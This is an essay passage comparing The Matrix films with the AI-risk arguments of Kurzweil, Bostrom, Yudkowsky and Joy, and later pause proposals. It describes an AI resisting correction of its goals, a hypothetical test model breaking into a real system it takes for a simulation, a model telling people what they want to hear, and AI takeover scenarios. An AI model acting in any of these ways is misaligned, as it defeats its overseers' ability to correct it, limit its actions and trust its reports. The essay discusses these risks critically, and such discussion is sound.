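The ending of *Revolutions* made the charge harder to sustain. *In defence of The Matrix*, by the critic Lamorna Ash in Engelsberg Ideas, describes how Neo travels to the machines' city and offers their leader a bargain. He will destroy Smith, who has become a threat to the machines too, in return for a truce. The truce saves Zion, which its defenders could not have done by fighting. Neo is blind by then but perceives the machines as energy, and their ruined-looking city appears to him as towers of light. Ash admired the Wachowskis for showing both versions of the city without choosing between them.

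*The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), which Lana Wachowski directed without her sister, goes further. The Mary Sue's *How Lana Wachowski Broke the Binary in The Matrix Resurrections* explains that Neo's sacrifice has led many machines to change sides. They live with humans in a new city, Io, where they help grow strawberries. Programs from the Matrix can also enter the real world, using millions of nanobots that cluster into human shapes.

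Nanobots were central to Kurzweil's own forecast, but as a way to merge people with machines. In Io, people and machines are allies but remain visibly distinct. The series eventually reflected his view that war was not inevitable, but not his reason for it, which was that people and machines would merge.

Niessen, a film scholar, thinks the series went too far in Kurzweil's direction. He criticizes it as transhumanist, by which he means a belief in harmony between humans and machines and in a humanity enhanced by technology. He sees this harmony in the truce at the end of *Revolutions* and again in *Resurrections*, and argues that the enemy in these films is bad code, such as Smith, rather than machines. He names Kurzweil as a prominent transhumanist, and objects that the philosophy ignores people's bodies and who controls the technology they depend on.

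Kurzweil and Niessen reach opposite verdicts partly because Niessen relies heavily on two films that did not exist when Kurzweil wrote. Niessen's account of the later films' politics is persuasive, but his claim that the series values minds and dismisses bodies is weaker. He supports it with the line "The body cannot live without the mind", which he quotes from the Morpheus of *Resurrections*, a program without a human body. In the 1999 film, the human Morpheus uses the same words to explain why people who die in the simulation also die outside it. That film also shows that the mind depends on the body. When Cypher betrays the crew and unplugs their bodies on the ship, they drop dead inside the Matrix.

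## Whether AI could turn on its makers

Kurzweil wrote that he could not rule out AI turning on its creators, and he cited Nick Bostrom on the danger, even though he was optimistic that the machines would be us. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) had defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers the world of the films, where people survive in huge numbers but have lost control of their future.

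Bostrom ranked the ways in which intelligent life might suddenly die out, roughly by probability. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, one place below the possibility that we are living in a simulation and someone shuts it down. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing that person. This danger doesn't depend on hostility, so it would remain even if Kurzweil is right that humans and machines will not form hostile camps.

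In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quoted Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and adding that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

### The chain of defences

Kurzweil's essay matches each of the three GNR dangers with a defence. Biotechnology would protect people from engineered germs at first, and nanotechnology would later do it better. Nanotechnology would also have to deal with dangerous nanobots until strong AI could take over. The only defence he names against malevolent AI is friendly AI.

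Kurzweil had given Congress more detail that April. He wanted a rapid effort to develop antiviral drugs, and complained that safety rules, which terrorists ignored, slowed the defenders. For nanotechnology, he imagined "police" nanobots that would hunt down rogue ones. He cited computer viruses as a precedent, because defenders had kept them to a nuisance level in an industry with almost no regulation.

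Bostrom was less confident that defenders would keep up. He cited Australian researchers who accidentally created a lethal mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for mice. Even among vaccinated mice, it killed half. He also thought a destructive nanobot would be much easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, which would leave a period of vulnerability.

Another weakness of the chain is that each technology that defends against one danger creates the next. Nanotechnology helps against germs but brings dangerous nanobots, and strong AI helps against nanobots but may turn malevolent. Nothing comes after strong AI, so the only defence left is a better kind of strong AI. Kurzweil admitted that nobody in 2003 could do anything to ensure that AI would be friendly, so his chain ends in an unsolved problem. He predicted the merger in the same essay but did not offer it as a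 solution at that point.

### What friendly AI would require

For friendly AI, Kurzweil cited an introduction to Yudkowsky's theory that his own website had published two years earlier. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) names the machines of *The Matrix* as examples of unfriendly AI, but argues that Hollywood gets the subject wrong by giving AIs human hostility and speeches of self-justification. Evolution built such reactions into people over millions of years, and neither hostility nor kindness would appear in source code on its own.

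To illustrate the problem, the article describes an AI whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red cars, the programmers try to change that goal. If the AI understands what they are doing, it can predict that it will paint fewer cars green after the change. That is a bad result by its present goal, so it resists. The article proposes that the AI treat its goals as probably right instead of certainly right, and understand that it got them from people who make mistakes. It would then treat a correction as useful information about what to do.

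Yudkowsky describes this as a small job compared with creating AI, but says programmers must do it before an AI can stop them. He urges them to start "today, not tomorrow", though he grants that nobody could be certain of success. Kurzweil's admission is compatible with that advice, since people can work on a problem before they can guarantee a solution.

The article also makes a point that is more awkward for Kurzweil, which is that more computing power makes AI easier to create but not easier to make friendly. The exponential growth behind all his forecasts would therefore bring the danger closer but not the defence. The problem is still open, and researchers have mostly called it "AI alignment" since about 2015, according to GreaterWrong's *friendly artificial intelligence*.

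### Whether merger could fill the gap

Torres quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman argued that merging with machines was people's best chance of surviving superintelligence. Kurzweil's closest argument is that machine thinking descends from human thinking. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) wrote that AI "will reflect our values" because in an important sense it will be us. But he also warned in the article that AI would enhance people's intelligence "regardless of our values", so that they could use it for good or harm.

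In 2000, Joy had rejected the idea that robots would be our descendants, predicting that they "would in no sense be our children". Today's language models learn from human writing, so they fit Kurzweil's description better than Joy's, but that does not make them safe. For example, a company might test a model's hacking skills in what it tells the model is a simulation, but accidentally connect it to the internet. The model might then break into a real system in pursuit of its task and dismiss any signs that the system was real.

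This model would mistake the real world for a simulation, which is close to the reverse of Neo's mistake in *The Matrix*. It would not be turning on its makers, and a human tester given the same false briefing might make the same mistake. But that does not help Kurzweil's argument much, because a machine that resembles reckless people may act recklessly much faster than they do.

In the 2024 article, Kurzweil described a less obvious risk, that a model might tell people what it thinks they want to hear instead of everything relevant that it knows. He expected this risk to grow as models became more powerful. He saw promise in research on getting models to reveal what they know, but thought people would be unable to understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even with an explanation. Humans often tell people what they want to hear, so an AI's descent from human thinking doesn't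 protect against this risk.

Fortune quotes Altman as saying that he gets nervous when he hears of people who would keep training a model because they think it is "a nice guy". He also asked whose values an aligned AI should have if different parts of humanity disagree. Deriving AI from human thinking doesn't settle that question, because people on every side of the disagreement contributed to the writing it is trained on.

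Merging with AI would not remove the problem. In 2024 Kurzweil expected people's thinking to be largely non-biological by the late 2030s, and asked where human decision-making would then be. If most of a person's thinking runs on AI, that person is only as trustworthy as the AI, and misalignment might be harder to notice there than in a separate machine.

Kurzweil had also warned Congress that hackers or software viruses could take over nanobots in the brain. A malevolent AI could presumably do the same, which would give it access to people who had merged with machines that it lacked with everyone else. Similarly, in the first film, Agents can take over the body of anyone still connected to the Matrix, but not that of Tank, who has no sockets.

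### The years before merger

Even if merging with AI would keep people safe from it, the merger might come too late. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) cites Kurzweil's forecasts that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029 and that merging with it will increase people's intelligence a billionfold by 2045. That leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the full merger. Kurzweil also forecasts that thinking will be largely non-biological by the late 2030s, which would shorten the gap to about ten years.

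If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year, as Kurzweil told Congress, it grows about a thousandfold even in ten years, and 65,000-fold in sixteen. Some people might have partial enhancements early on, but most of humanity would live for years alongside machines that were getting further ahead of them. Friendly AI would have to work from the start of that period.

Some forecasters think the period could begin sooner. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50. They also disagreed about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a meaningful risk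 of an AI takeover within six to twelve months, and a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

These estimates are too far apart to treat as measurements. But if any of the earlier dates is right, the gap between strong AI and the merger widens, unless the merger also comes sooner. Kurzweil could reply that strong AI would speed up the merger by designing the nanobots. That might be true, but people would then be letting an AI design devices for their brains before they knew whether to trust it.

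Kurzweil's best reply in the essay, which does not depend on dates, is that people have never had a guaranteed defence against human intelligence either, and that only better human intelligence has kept it in check. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty, because societies have survived clever criminals and tyrants without first proving that they could.

However, those checks worked partly because no human is enormously more capable than the rest. A tyrant has to sleep, needs thousands of others to obey, and eventually dies. An AI might have none of these limits. Kurzweil's comparison also requires the better intelligence to be at least as capable as the dangerous one, and to be ready in time. Yudkowsky argues in his article that developers should address friendliness before the other advanced technologies, because friendly AI would help people develop nanotechnology safely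 more than nanotechnology would help them develop friendly AI. Kurzweil put friendliness last because he followed the order in which he expected the technologies to arrive.

### Joy and relinquishment

Joy instead proposed avoiding the race between dangers and defences. He began to worry after meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, and thought Kurzweil's book understated the risks. The GNR technologies frightened him because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, one nanobot could become many, and a small group might need only knowledge to make the first.

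Bill Joy rejected technological shields because he expected them to be as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. A nanotechnological immune system for the planet, for example, might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. Kurzweil answered that people sometimes get autoimmune diseases too, but nobody would choose to live without an immune system. His argument is weaker for a planetary shield, which engineers would have to get right the first time, than for the human immune system, which evolution has tested over millions of years.

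Joy defined relinquishment as a decision "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' abandonment of biological weapons, followed by the international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and an ethical code under which scientists would expose violations. He admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom because of the inspections.

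Kurzweil's essay dismisses relinquishment as something only a totalitarian state could carry out, by banning all technology. This is an unfair description of Joy's proposal, which was to restrict certain dangerous lines of work. Joy praised the Industrial Revolution and wrote, "I am not a Luddite." He had helped create widely used software, including a version of the Unix operating system.

Kurzweil's written testimony had been more generous than the essay. In it, he attributed the wish to give up all technology to Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and said that he and Joy disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He favoured a fine-grained version, in which engineers would agree not to build devices that could replicate in the natural environment, and any replicator would have to get its instructions from a secure central server. Like Joy, he was willing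 to have laboratories monitored, and he wanted both regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

A better objection to Joy is that bans are hard to enforce. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More replied that governments had failed to stop nuclear technology from spreading, even though it was relatively easy to detect. Joy's own example, the 1972 convention, had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. This supports Kurzweil's warning that broad bans would drive work underground, without relying on a comparison with totalitarianism.

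Kurzweil took that comparison from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). He returned to it in The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, where he said the danger of giving up broad areas of knowledge was the book's "primary moral". But Huxley's World State depends on technology to grow its citizens in bottles, condition them in their sleep and keep them content with a drug.

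Kurzweil was partly right, because the state's rulers suppress scientific research and labour-saving inventions to keep society stable. But they also use whatever technology helps them control people. The novel is a good warning about governments that decide which knowledge to allow, but a poor illustration of a state that bans technology. It could just as easily serve as a warning about nanobots in the brain.

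### Slowing down without a ban

The argument about relinquishment resumed in 2023, when the signers of an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed. He found the criterion "too vague to be practical" and thought those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. He preferred to address the signers' safety concerns in a "more tailored way" that would not hold up work in medicine, education and energy.

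His position had barely changed a year later. In the 2024 article he wrote that it was very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability. He put some hope in the market, which would reward AI that solved people's problems, but he also expected military powers to race for superintelligence and perhaps neglect safety.

By 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking for limits. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reported that a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had quit the industry, saying that the people building AI privately believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. According to CBS News' *Anthropic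 CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he described AI's exponential growth as a "warning sign", whereas Kurzweil has spent his career treating exponential growth in technology as good news.

Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei, while the White House pushed back. Goertzel, an AI researcher himself, called the proposal dubious.

Developers could slow down without stopping, for example by agreeing to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

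Some of Kurzweil's old objections apply to a plan like this more than others. It would not require a totalitarian state or a ban on all technology. It might be easier to enforce than Joy's, because training the most advanced models takes large data centres, which are harder to hide than a small biology laboratory. That advantage could shrink as computing gets cheaper. Rivals could still refuse to wait, and somebody would have to define "much stronger" more clearly than the 2023 letter defined "more powerful".

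In other respects, such a plan resembles what Kurzweil once recommended. A letter in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, which shares whole sentences with his testimony, says fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem but would allow "more time to develop the necessary defensive technologies". Christiano wants to pause frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready, for much the same reason. A 90-day wait would barely bring the merger closer, but evaluators could use it to look for signs that a model is unsafe before it helps build its successor.
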